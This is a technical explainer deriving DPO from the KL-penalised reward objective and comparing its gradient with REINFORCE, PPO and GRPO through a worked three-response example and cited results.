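# Direct preference optimisation and policy-gradient methods for language models: how they are related

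## Rewards, preferences and the two ways of training on them

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and policy-gradient methods are two ways of adjusting a language model after its initial training on text, which teaches it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers usually fine-tune the model on sample answers first, then use DPO or a policy-gradient method to train it towards answers that people prefer or that pass some check. In a policy-gradient method, the model generates answers, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number, called its reward, and the training step raises the probability of the answers that scored well. DPO in its basic form uses a fixed set of answer pairs, each labelled to show which answer is better. It fits the model to those labels with a supervised loss, without generating new answers or assigning scores.

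DPO and policy-gradient methods have little in common as procedures, but they are connected through their objective, which is expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Earlier work had maximised this objective with policy gradients, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived DPO from it in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

### Policy, reward and penalty

A model writes a response token by token, and at each position it has a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of the whole response is the product of these, as Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, set out in their tutorial:

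π_θ(y|x) = ∏ₜ π_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, y the response, yₜ its token at position t, and θ the model's parameters, the numbers that training changes. In reinforcement learning a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. The language model is a policy π_θ whose actions are complete responses. Its expected reward on a prompt weights the reward of every possible response by that response's probability:

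E[r] = Σ_y π_θ(y|x) r(x, y)

Real training averages over many prompts as well, but one prompt is enough for the algebra.

Maximising expected reward alone causes trouble when the reward comes from a learned model. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for holding the policy back: the reward model is accurate only on the kind of text it has seen, and an unrestrained policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. The usual restraint is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a frozen reference policy π_ref:

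KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π_θ(y|x) log [π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

This quantity is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. In practice, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, note, the reference is the fine-tuned model from which training starts. Subtracting the divergence with a strength β > 0 gives the penalised objective:

J = E[r] − β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

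Both terms are averages over responses from π_θ, so J can be written as a single average of r − β log ρ, where ρ is the probability ratio π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). The penalty therefore lowers the reward of each response that has become more probable than it was under the reference, and raises the reward of each response that has become less probable.

### A prompt with three possible responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. Only A is correct and earns a reward of 1, and β is 0.5. So far, training has doubled A's probability, reduced B's and left C's unchanged.

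| Response | π_ref | π_θ | Reward | Ratio π_θ/π_ref | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 2 | 0.649 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.176 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0.176 |

The expected reward of π_θ is 0.4. Its divergence from the reference is 0.4 log 2 + 0.2 log 0.5 + 0.4 log 1 = 0.139, with natural logarithms, so J = 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.139 = 0.331. The reference policy has zero divergence from itself, so its J equals its expected reward, 0.2. A policy that always answers A has expected reward 1 but a divergence of log 5 = 1.609, so its J is 0.195, slightly lower than with no training.

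The last column comes from a closed formula. Define

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

The normalising constant Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this definition for r and putting the result into J, a step that Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, works through line by line, gives

J = β log Z(x) − β KL(π_θ ‖ π_opt)

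The first term does not depend on θ and the second is never positive, so J is largest when π_θ equals π_opt. In the example, the unnormalised weights are 0.2 × e² = 1.478 for A and 0.4 each for B and C. Their sum, Z, is 2.278, and dividing the weights by Z gives a π_opt of about (0.649, 0.176, 0.176), where J is 0.412. At this optimum, the penalised reward r − β log ρ is also 0.412 for each of the three responses, so moving probability from one response to another cannot increase J.

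The formula is correct for a real model but nearly useless for computing the optimum, because Z sums over every possible response. Meta's Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, according to Zeng and colleagues, so there are some 16 billion possible responses of just two tokens. Training has to approach the optimum some other way.

### The policy gradient

The direct route is to follow the gradient of expected reward. The sum over all responses looks like an obstacle again, but a trick with logarithms turns it into an average that sampling can estimate:

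∇E[r] = Σ_y r(x, y) ∇π_θ(y|x)

= Σ_y π_θ(y|x) r(x, y) ∇log π_θ(y|x)

= the average of r(x, y) ∇log π_θ(y|x) over responses y drawn from π_θ

The first line holds because the reward of a given response does not depend on θ. The second uses ∇log π = ∇π/π. The third rewrites the weighted sum as an average. The vector ∇log π_θ(y|x) is the score function of y, and a small step along it makes y more probable. So the algorithm, which Williams published in 1992 as REINFORCE, samples responses, multiplies each one's score function by its reward, and steps along the mean.

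The policy has one free parameter for each of the three responses, and its probabilities come from exponentiating and normalising these parameters (a softmax). The score function of a response is 1 − π_θ in that response's own coordinate and −π_θ in each of the others. For A it is (0.6, −0.2, −0.4). Only A is rewarded, and the policy produces A with probability 0.4, so the policy gradient is 0.4 × (0.6, −0.2, −0.4) = (0.24, −0.08, −0.16).

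An estimate from a few samples is noisy. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline b from the reward, a number that may depend on the prompt but not on the sampled response; the difference r − b is the advantage. On-policy, that is, with responses from the current model, the baseline changes nothing on average:

Σ_y π_θ(y|x) b ∇log π_θ(y|x) = b Σ_y ∇π_θ(y|x) = b ∇1 = 0

Subtracting a baseline b from the reward leaves the average gradient unchanged, because probabilities always add up to one and the gradient of their sum is therefore zero. With b = 0.4, the expected reward in the example, the advantages are 0.6, −0.4 and −0.4, and the average gradient is still (0.24, −0.08, −0.16). The variance of a single-sample estimate, summed over the three coordinates, falls from 0.134 to 0.058. Methods differ mostly in how they choose b. Some train a second network, a critic, to predict the reward.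 REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) instead samples several responses to one prompt and uses the mean reward of the others as the baseline for each response.

Differentiating J produces an extra term because log ρ depends on θ, but that term is −β times the average score function, which is zero by the same identity. The gradient of J is therefore the ordinary policy gradient with r − β log ρ in place of r. In the example, the penalised rewards are 0.653, 0.347 and 0, and the gradient becomes (0.129, 0.003, −0.132). B would have lost probability without the penalty, but its parameter now barely changes because B is already at half its reference probability, and only C's parameter decreases.

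### Responses that another policy wrote

The derivation needs fresh responses from the current model after every update, and generating them is slow. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists how practice departs from this: generation and training run at different speeds, feedback arrives late, and developers want to reuse old data. Training is then off-policy, meaning that the responses come from a separate behaviour policy μ, which may be an older copy of the model or another source.

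Importance sampling corrects for the mismatch. Multiply and divide by μ(y|x), and an average over π_θ becomes an average over μ with a weight:

∇E[r] = the average of [π_θ(y|x)/μ(y|x)] (r(x, y) − b) ∇log π_θ(y|x) over responses y drawn from μ

This requires μ to give nonzero probability to every response that π_θ can produce. Suppose the reference policy wrote the data in the example. Response A then makes up 20% of the draws, but the current policy would produce it 40% of the time, so each draw of A gets a weight of 2 to correct for this. Without the weights, the argument for the baseline also fails. The unweighted average score function under these data is (−0.2, 0.2, 0) rather than zero, so subtracting a baseline would change the average update.

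Long responses make the weights unmanageable. The ratio for a response is a product over its tokens, so if each of 500 tokens is just 2% more probable under π_θ than under μ, the product is about 20,000. Yao and colleagues describe the common solution, which is to give each token its own ratio instead of the ratio of the whole response. This biases the gradient estimate, although older theory still guarantees improvement as long as the two policies stay close. Another solution is to train on recent responses. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a run with one update per batch of responses, which keeps the ratio at exactly 1. In *Apertus 1.5*, a report on a family of open Swiss models, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) ran some experiments with responses from policies up to two versions old.

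*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO uses the ratio ρ of a token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that produced the batch, and allows several updates on one batch by removing the incentive to push ρ far from 1. It maximises the average of min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Â), where Â is the estimated advantage, clip limits ρ to the interval from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, and ε is typically 0.2. In the example, suppose each response is one token from the reference policy, and the baseline is that policy's expected reward, 0.2. Response A has ratio 2 and advantage 0.8. The minimum is 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, a constant, so A contributes no gradient. B has ratio 0.5 and advantage −0.2, and the minimum is 0.8 × −0.2 = −0.16, again a constant. If B's ratio had instead risen to 2,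 the minimum would be the unclipped −0.4, and the gradient would still push the ratio back down. Clipping thus ignores a change in the ratio only where the change would raise the objective, so the clipped objective is a lower bound on the unclipped one. Schulman and colleagues tested PPO on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1. PPO with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the same objective without clipping averaged −0.39, mostly because of one task that went very badly. It is less clear how far this carries over to language models. Zeng and colleagues relay an argument that gradients in language-model fine-tuning are not noisy enough to need so much caution, and developers use both PPO and plainer forms of REINFORCE.

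### From preferences to rewards

All of this presupposes a reward. For many tasks nobody can write one down, but people can say which of two answers they like better. The Bradley–Terry model connects the two kinds of information. It gives the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ as

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function. Zeng and colleagues derive it from a picture of noisy judgement. The judge perceives each reward plus an independent random error and picks the larger sum, and if the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, the formula follows exactly. With the rewards of the example, people would choose A over B with probability σ(1) = 0.731, and between B and C they would toss a coin.

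The predicted preference between two responses depends only on the difference between their rewards. Rewards of (11, 10, 10) therefore predict the same choices as (1, 0, 0), and the two cannot be distinguished using any amount of preference data. Rafailov and colleagues show that two rewards also lead to the same optimal policy if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, so this ambiguity does no harm. The added amount multiplies every weight in π_opt by the same factor, which cancels when we divide by Z. The scale of the rewards does matter. Doubling (1, 0, 0) to (2, 0, 0) raises the predicted preference for A over B to 0.881 and, if β is unchanged, moves the optimal policy further from the reference.

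By giving each response a single reward, the model assumes that preferences put all responses in one order. It therefore cannot fit a group of people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually has two steps. Developers first fit a reward model r to labelled pairs by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the chosen response and y_l the rejected one. They then maximise J for that reward with a policy-gradient method, often PPO. DPO merges the two steps by replacing the reward in that loss with β log ρ, which is computed from the policy itself.

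### Two ratios with the same numerator

PPO and DPO use different probability ratios, which are easy to confuse because both have π_θ(y|x) in the numerator. PPO divides by the response's probability under the behaviour policy, which generated the batch. This ratio corrects for sampling and returns to 1 each time the model generates new data. DPO divides by the response's probability under the reference policy. This ratio measures how far training has moved that probability since the start, regardless of where the response came from. An RLHF run with PPO uses both ratios, the first in the clipping and the second in the penalty.

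The two coincide only if the reference model generated the data. Rafailov and colleagues start with this case, sampling both responses in each pair from π_ref and having people label them. They also expect developers to reuse public datasets. If the model that generated such a dataset is available, they use it as the reference. If not, they first fine-tune a model on the chosen responses and use that, which reduces the mismatch but doesn't eliminate it.

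Current datasets often contain responses that differ greatly from the reference model's. For the offline part of their DPO training, Xu and colleagues generated responses with 24 models, with 0.5 billion to 675 billion parameters, and paired the highest-scoring response to each prompt with the lowest-scoring one. Lambert reports that the developers of two other open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, took every chosen response from a model with 32 billion parameters and every rejected response from one with 0.6 billion. The two responses in each of these pairs therefore come from different behaviour policies.

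In the example, suppose another model with probabilities (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) generated the data. The ratios to the behaviour policy are then 0.8, 0.8 and 1.6, while the ratios to the reference are still 2, 0.5 and 1. An importance-sampling correction would shrink the contribution of A, which is more common in this dataset than under the policy. The DPO ratio instead shows that the policy has doubled A's probability relative to the reference. Using that ratio as an importance weight would overweight A by a factor of 2.5.

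### Where developers use each family

In 2026 the choice depends largely on what can score an answer. Where a program can check it, as with a sum or code that comes with tests, developers use policy gradients. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that one such stage needs no reward model, whose noise could dominate the gradient, because every prompt has an unambiguous check. The survey *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a general shift of reinforcement learning from preferences towards checkable capabilities. Helpfulness and conversation have no such check, and developers train for them in different ways. Xu and colleagues trained on checkable tasks first and then applied DPO. For the model with 8 billion parameters they used pairs freshly sampled from the model, and the DPO stages raised its average over their development benchmarks from 49.3% to 54.8%. For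 the model with 70 billion they used both fixed and fresh pairs, and the average rose from 55.3% to 61.2%. *Thomson* (2026) reverses the order. It describes reinforcement learning on the model's own responses as the most direct method but a resource-intensive one, and first uses DPO to teach output formats and the model's identity with fewer resources. *Rufus-Air* (2026) does not use DPO for open-ended tasks. It trains with policy gradients against a reward model, so that the reward applies to what the policy itself writes. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) also uses reinforcement learning, first on checkable tasks and then on human feedback.

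## Deriving the DPO loss and comparing its gradient with a policy gradient

DPO starts from the closed-form expression for the policy that maximises J. This expression contains a constant, Z(x), that takes too much compute to calculate. Z(x) cancels in a comparison of two responses to the same prompt, and preference data consist entirely of such comparisons.

### From the optimal policy to a loss on pairs

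Rafailov and colleagues solve this formula for the reward. Taking logarithms and multiplying by β gives

r(x, y) = β log [π_opt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

In the example, A has a probability of 0.649 under the optimal policy and 0.2 under the reference, so the first term for A is 0.5 × log(0.649/0.2) = 0.588. The second term is 0.5 × log 2.278 = 0.412, and the two add up to A's reward of 1. For B and C, the first term is −0.412, so the sum is 0 for each.

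The second term still contains Z(x), but it is the same for every response to the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term cancels:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ( β log [π_opt(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log [π_opt(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)] )

For A and B the difference is 0.588 + 0.412 = 1, which gives the correct preference probability, σ(1) = 0.731.

Up to this point the algebra only describes the optimal policy, which nobody has. To get a training method, Rafailov and colleagues put the trainable policy π_θ in its place and choose θ to make the observed labels as probable as possible. Let h be the log-ratio gap between the chosen response y_w and the rejected response y_l:

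h = log [π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − log [π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]

The DPO loss for one pair is then

L = −log σ(βh)

and training minimises its average over the dataset. The quantity β log ρ, which stands where a reward model's loss has the reward, is the implicit reward. Computing the loss takes four log-probabilities, two from each model. Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, notes that developers can compute the reference model's two before training starts, which cuts peak memory by half.

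In the example, π_θ has doubled A's probability and halved B's, so h = log 2 − log 0.5 = 1.386 and βh = 0.693. Used as a reward model, this policy predicts that people prefer A to B with probability σ(0.693) = 2/3, below the true 0.731. If a person chose A, the loss is −log(2/3) = 0.405, down from log 2 = 0.693 at the reference policy, where h is zero for every pair.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that restricting rewards to the form β log ρ does not limit the preferences they can express, provided that π_ref gives every response a positive probability. Rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt imply the same preferences, and exactly one reward in each such group has the required form, the one for which Z(x) equals 1. In the example here, subtracting 0.412 from the rewards (1, 0, 0) gives that reward, (0.588, −0.412, −0.412). The constant for each prompt also cancels in rankings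 of several responses, although pairs are far more common in practice.

### The gradient

Write s(y) for the score function ∇log π_θ(y|x). The derivative of log σ(u) is 1 − σ(u), which equals σ(−u). With u = βh, and with a reference policy that does not depend on θ, the chain rule gives

∇L = −β σ(−βh) [s(y_w) − s(y_l)]

Gradient descent moves against ∇L, so it adds a multiple of s(y_w) and subtracts the same multiple of s(y_l). The multiple, βσ(−βh), is the pair weight. Its second factor, which Lambert calls "how wrong" in *Lecture 6*, is the probability of the opposite label under the implicit reward. The original paper gives the correct gradient in its main text, but its appendix swaps the chosen and rejected responses inside σ.

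Rafailov and colleagues also tried a version without the weight, which raises the log-probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones at a constant rate. They found that the language model could degenerate into meaningless text. The next section covers how the weight changes as h grows.

A response's score function is the sum of its tokens' score functions, so in the DPO update every token of the chosen response has the coefficient +βσ(−βh) and every token of the rejected response has −βσ(−βh), as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) sets out. If a rejected answer has one wrong step and twenty correct ones, DPO pushes down every token in it with the same weight.

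For the pair (A, B) with A chosen, σ(−0.693) is 1/3 and the pair weight is 1/6. The two score functions are (0.6, −0.2, −0.4) and (−0.4, 0.8, −0.4), and their difference is (1, −1, 0). Multiplying this difference by the pair weight gives a descent step of (1/6, −1/6, 0) in the logits, which are the inputs to the softmax. The third entry is zero for any policy because C's coordinate is the same in both score functions.

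### Averaging over noisy labels

People disagree, so the same pair can receive either label. Let p be the probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂, and let h now be the log-ratio gap of y₁ over y₂. When a person picks y₁, the step is βσ(−βh)[s(y₁) − s(y₂)]. When a person picks y₂, the roles reverse and the step is −βσ(βh)[s(y₁) − s(y₂)]. Since σ(−βh) = 1 − σ(βh), the average is

β [p − σ(βh)] [s(y₁) − s(y₂)]

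The bracket is the true preference probability minus the probability the policy predicts. In the example, the 73.1% of labels that favour A each push A's logit up by 1/6, and the 26.9% that favour B each push it down by 1/3, for an average upward push of 0.032. A label favouring B moves the parameters twice as far as one favouring A because the policy already predicts A.

If the Bradley–Terry model holds, p is σ of the reward gap, so the bracket compares two values of the same function. The slope of σ is 1/4 at zero and smaller elsewhere. When both gaps are small,

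p − σ(βh) ≈ ¼ [r(y₁) − r(y₂) − βh]

The right-hand side contains the penalised reward from the gradient of J, r − β log ρ, for y₁ minus that for y₂. Any baseline common to both responses cancels in the subtraction, so the right-hand side is also a quarter of the difference between their penalised advantages. For A and B, the approximation gives 0.077, and the exact value is 0.064.

### The policy gradient in the same form

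The gradient of J is an average over single responses, but it too has a pairwise form, which Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, use to compare the methods. Draw a second response y′ from the current policy, independently of y, and subtract its penalised reward as a baseline. This leaves the average unchanged. Then exchange the roles of y and y′ and take the mean of the two expressions:

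∇J = ½ × the average of [r(y) − r(y′) − βh] [s(y) − s(y′)] over y and y′ drawn from π_θ

DPO and the policy gradient thus both add up differences of score functions. In the policy gradient, the current policy determines how often each pair occurs, and the weight is the penalised reward difference itself. In DPO, the dataset determines how often each pair occurs, and the logistic function compresses both gaps before the subtraction. The three pairs in the example have these values:

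| Pair | Chance that π_θ draws it | Reward gap − βh | p − σ(βh) | Four times p − σ(βh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.16 | 0.307 | 0.064 | 0.258 |
| A, C | 0.32 | 0.653 | 0.145 | 0.581 |
| B, C | 0.16 | 0.347 | 0.086 | 0.343 |

In the remaining 36% of draws, the two responses are identical and contribute nothing. The policy-gradient terms sum to (0.129, 0.003, −0.132), the gradient of J from the previous section. If the pairs for DPO were also sampled from π_θ and the labels were averaged, the DPO step multiplied by the constant 2/β would be (0.114, 0.007, −0.120), which points in almost the same direction as the policy gradient.

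The two gradients differ more when rewards are large. If A's reward were 10 instead of 1, the policy gradient would weight the pair (A, B) 27 times as heavily as (B, C), but DPO only about four times as heavily. This is because DPO's weight is a difference between two probabilities, which cannot exceed 1 however much better one response is.

*PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) corrects part of this mismatch by changing how pairs are sampled. Some pairs come from the current policy. In the others, one response comes from a policy that exaggerates the current policy's departures from the reference, and the other from a policy that partly reverses them. This makes pairs with a large log-ratio gap more frequent, by exactly the factor that offsets the flatter slope of σ at βh. The paper proves that, with this sampling and a suitable weight for each prompt, the DPO gradient equals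 a negative constant times the gradient of J, plus a second-order error. The constant is negative because DPO minimises a loss. In the example, the step becomes (0.119, 0.005, −0.124) up to a constant factor, which is closer to the policy gradient but not equal to it.

The proof bounds the error by a multiple of the squared difference between the reward gap and βh. That multiple contains the factor 0.1 × (1 + e^{2R}), where R is the largest absolute value of the true and implicit rewards. The factor is 0.84 for R = 1 and over 2,000 for R = 5, so the guarantee is only informative when rewards are small or the policy already fits them well. An experiment by Shi, Song and colleagues is consistent with this. They trained GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) using both RLHF and DPO with freshly sampled pairs, multiplied the reward by 0.4, 1 or 4, and found that RLHF's advantage grew with the scale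 of the reward.

Better-chosen pairs also helped in a more realistic test, in which Feng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B using a strong reward model in place of human labellers. Their sampling method reached higher reward at a lower divergence from the reference model than the alternatives they tried. When they collected new pairs after each pass over the data, the method reduced labelling and computation by more than 40%.

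### The first step is REINFORCE with rewards of +1 and −1

At the start of training π_θ equals π_ref, every log-ratio is zero, and σ(−βh) is 1/2 for every pair. The descent step is

−∇L = (β/2) [s(y_w) − s(y_l)]

If REINFORCE is applied to two responses, with a reward of +1 for the chosen one and −1 for the rejected one, its gradient estimate is the mean of reward times score function, ½[s(y_w) − s(y_l)]. The DPO step is β times this estimate, so the two updates are identical up to the learning rate. For the pair (A, B) in the example, REINFORCE gives (0.5, −0.5, 0) and DPO gives (0.25, −0.25, 0).

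This identity holds for any pair, but it makes DPO's first step a policy gradient only if the reference policy generated both responses. Even then, the step is the one that most rapidly increases the chance of beating a response from the reference policy, because +1 and −1 record which response won but not by how much. In the example, DPO's first step, averaged over labels and all pairs that the reference policy can draw, is (0.037, −0.018, −0.018), and the gradient of J at the reference is (0.16, −0.08, −0.08). The two point in exactly the same direction because the rewards take only two values, which makes the chance of winning a linear function of the reward. With three or more reward levels, the directions would generally differ a little.

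After that step, each pair's weight moves away from β/2 by a different amount. If the dataset is fixed, its responses are also no longer samples from the current policy. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) extends the comparison beyond the first step for binary rewards and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a policy-gradient method that compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt. It proves that the unclipped GRPO gradient and the DPO gradient are both positively weighted averages of chosen-minus-rejected score differences, and calls the methods pairwise equivalent up to those weights. This guarantees that the gradients share a direction for a single pair, but not over many pairs, where the direction of the sum depends on the weights.

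### Term by term

A policy-gradient method trains on the model's own responses, so it hardly changes those that the model almost never produces. DPO updates any response that appears in a pair, however improbable it has become, and directly changes nothing else. In the logit space of the example:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO step on (A, B), A chosen | +0.167 | −0.167 | 0 |
| Exact policy gradient of J | +0.129 | +0.003 | −0.132 |

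In a small DPO step, three quarters of the probability A gains comes from B and one quarter from C. C loses probability only because the total must remain 1. In a small policy-gradient step, all of A's gain comes from C, because the penalty keeps B's probability from falling. A small DPO step on this one pair raises J about half as much as a policy-gradient step of the same length.

The weights in the two gradients contain different information. In a policy-gradient method, the reward measures how good a response is, and doubling every reward doubles the reward part of the gradient. A single preference label doesn't measure how much better the chosen response is. DPO can recover the size of a reward gap only from how often people choose each response, through p, and many datasets have just one label per pair. The two methods also apply the penalty differently. A policy-gradient method subtracts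 β log ρ from the reward of each response. In DPO, the same logarithms appear inside σ and reduce the pair weight as log ρ for the chosen response rises relative to log ρ for the rejected one.

In DPO, each response in a pair serves as the baseline for the other. Adding the same constant to both implicit rewards leaves the loss and its gradient exactly unchanged for every pair, even when the responses come from another model, whereas the usual argument for subtracting a baseline in a policy gradient requires on-policy samples. Rafailov and colleagues describe β log Z(x), which cancels in DPO, as the natural baseline for the penalised objective, and say that a policy gradient without it could have high variance.

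When a policy-gradient method computes its baseline from other samples, its treatment of a pair of responses can depend on those samples. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) gives an example with GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation. Two responses with rewards 1.0 and 0.6 have advantages that differ by 2 when they are the whole group. Adding two worse responses, with rewards 0.3 and −0.2, shrinks the difference to about 0.9. In DPO, a pair's log-ratio gap does not depend on the other responses in the batch.

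The methods also stop under different conditions. The label-averaged DPO update for a pair is zero when σ(βh) = p, which under Bradley–Terry means βh equals the reward gap. If the data contain only one label for the pair, the update never reaches zero, because σ(−βh) is positive for every finite h. The policy gradient is zero when all responses the policy can produce have the same penalised reward. For two responses, this again means βh equals the reward gap, so with enough labels and pairs both methods stop at the same policy.

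### A shared optimum, but not a shared path

The derivation proves that the two-step RLHF procedure and DPO have the same solution under certain conditions. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) proves that if the reward-model loss has a minimiser on a given dataset, which need not be large, the optimal policy for that reward also minimises the DPO loss on the same dataset. A reward and its optimal policy have the same loss, so a policy with a lower DPO loss would imply a reward with a lower reward-model loss, contradicting the assumption that the original reward was the minimiser.

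The condition can fail on small datasets. If every person who compared A with B chose A, a larger reward gap always lowers the loss, and there is no minimiser. If many people compare the pair and some choose B, the gap settles at a finite value. To recover the true optimum of J, the fitted preferences must also approach the real ones, which requires the Bradley–Terry model to be correct and the dataset to be large.

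The pairs must cover the responses as well. Suppose the example's dataset contains only the pair (A, B), with many labels. Starting from the reference, DPO raises A's logit and lowers B's by equal amounts. The π_θ of the example lies on this path. Training stops when h reaches 2, at probabilities of (0.498, 0.135, 0.367). J is 0.360 there, compared with 0.412 at the optimum. Both policies fit the labels perfectly, and the data cannot distinguish them because no label compares C with another response.

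Finally, the policy must be able to assign any set of probabilities to the responses. A real network shares its parameters among all prompts and responses, and Shi, Song and colleagues show that DPO and RLHF can then arrive at different policies (discussed in a later section). Both methods have π_opt as their solution if π_ref has full support, the pairs connect all the responses, the preference data are correct and sufficient, and the policy is unrestricted.

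The methods can still make different updates and need different numbers of steps. Even DPO's updates depend on which pairs it trains on. Shi, Zhou and Du (2024), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, analyse a softmax policy with one free parameter per response, exact gradients and rewards between 0 and 1. When pairs are drawn uniformly from all responses, the largest difference between a reward gap and βh is at most 0.588^T after T steps, or about 0.005 after ten. A mixture that draws more pairs with large gaps converges quadratically, so the number of correct digits roughly doubles at each step close to the solution. On a safety dataset, a practical version of that sampler improved on ordinary DPO by more than 7.4%.

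RLHF and DPO also differ in how much data they need. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) studies rewards that are linear in one set of features and policies whose logits are linear in another. With n comparisons, and leaving aside an error that both methods incur because of the penalty, the shortfall in expected reward scales as √(d_R/n) for RLHF and as d_P/(βn) for DPO, where d_R and d_P are the numbers of reward and policy features. Four times as much data halves the first quantity and quarters the second, but a large d_P or a small β makes the second larger. The optimisation error shrinks like e^{−t} after t steps of a policy-gradient variant and like (1 − β/n)^t for gradient descent on the DPO loss. The policy-gradient rate is much faster, but RLHF must first fit its reward model, and the error of that stage shrinks only like (1 −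 1/n)^t.

Rafailov and colleagues found a difference in the opposite direction when they trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews positively. Every 100 steps, they measured the policy's reward, using a sentiment classifier, and its divergence from the reference. DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO had direct access to the classifier's scores. The two methods had the same objective and therefore the same optimum, but they reached clearly different policies in practice. The models were small and the task was simple, and the result reflects the PPO implementations of 2023 as much as policy gradients in general.

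## How the probability ratio scales the DPO gradient

The DPO gradient multiplies the difference of two score functions by the pair weight, βσ(−βh). Because h is a difference of logarithms, the factor σ(−βh) can also be written with the probability ratios themselves. Let ρ_w and ρ_l be the ratios π_θ/π_ref of the chosen and the rejected response. Then e^{βh} = (ρ_w/ρ_l)^β, and

σ(−βh) = 1/(1 + e^{βh}) = ρ_l^β / (ρ_w^β + ρ_l^β)

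In the running example, β is 0.5, the chosen response A has ratio 2, and the rejected response B has ratio 0.5. The factor is 0.707/(1.414 + 0.707) = 1/3, as in the previous section.

An importance-weighted policy gradient also contains probability ratios, but with exponent 1. If the reference policy generated the data, the ratio to the behaviour policy equals the ratio to the reference. The policy gradient then multiplies each score function by its ratio, 2 for A and 0.5 for B, as well as by its advantage. DPO gives both score functions the same weight, which depends on both ratios raised to the power β.

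If training makes A more probable, A's importance weight rises, but the DPO factor falls because the policy already separates A from B. An importance weight has no upper limit, but the pair weight never rises above β, twice its starting value, because the DPO factor cannot exceed 1.

### Long responses

The exponent matters most for long responses, where ratios become extreme. Suppose training has made each token of a 500-token chosen response 1% more probable and each token of a 500-token rejected response 1% less probable. The ratios of the whole responses are 1.01^500 ≈ 145 and 0.99^500 ≈ 0.0066. With importance weights, the chosen response would count about 22,000 times as much as the rejected one, and a few such responses would dominate any batch. The DPO factor depends on β:

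| β | ρ_w^β | ρ_l^β | Factor σ(−βh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 145 | 0.0066 | 0.00005 |
| 0.5 | 12.0 | 0.081 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 1.64 | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| 0.01 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.475 |

With β = 0.1, a common setting, the gradient's scaling factor has only fallen from 0.5 to 0.27, so the pair still contributes to training. PPO avoids extreme products by using a separate ratio for each token, while DPO keeps the product over the whole response and reduces its effect by raising it to the power β.

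This protection weakens as responses get longer, because h grows in proportion to length. If the responses had 5,000 tokens and the same 1% changes, h would be about 100. With β = 0.1, the factor would then be 0.00005, the same as for 500 tokens with β = 1.

Flattening the ratio also means that rejected responses continue to affect the gradient after the model has stopped producing them. If a rejected response becomes a thousand times less probable while the chosen one's probability stays the same, the rejected response's importance weight falls from 1 to 0.001. With β = 0.1, the DPO factor falls only from 0.5 to 0.33.

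### The derivative with respect to the rejected probability

Written with ratios, the loss for one pair is log[1 + (ρ_l/ρ_w)^β]. Its derivatives with respect to the two response probabilities, π_l for the rejected response and π_w for the chosen one, are

∂L/∂π_l = βσ(−βh)/π_l and ∂L/∂π_w = −βσ(−βh)/π_w

When π_l is small, the factor σ(−βh) is close to (ρ_l/ρ_w)^β, so it shrinks in proportion to π_l^β. The derivative with respect to π_l, the probability of the rejected response, then scales as π_l^(β−1), which grows without limit as π_l falls if β is below 1. The derivative with respect to π_w, the probability of the chosen response, scales as π_l^β and vanishes. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) conclude from this in *3D-Properties* that DPO gradually stops promoting chosen responses and only suppresses rejected ones.

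In the example, the derivative is 0.83 for B and −0.42 for A. If B's probability falls from 0.2 to 0.002 while A's stays at 0.4, the derivatives become 11.9 for B and −0.06 for A.

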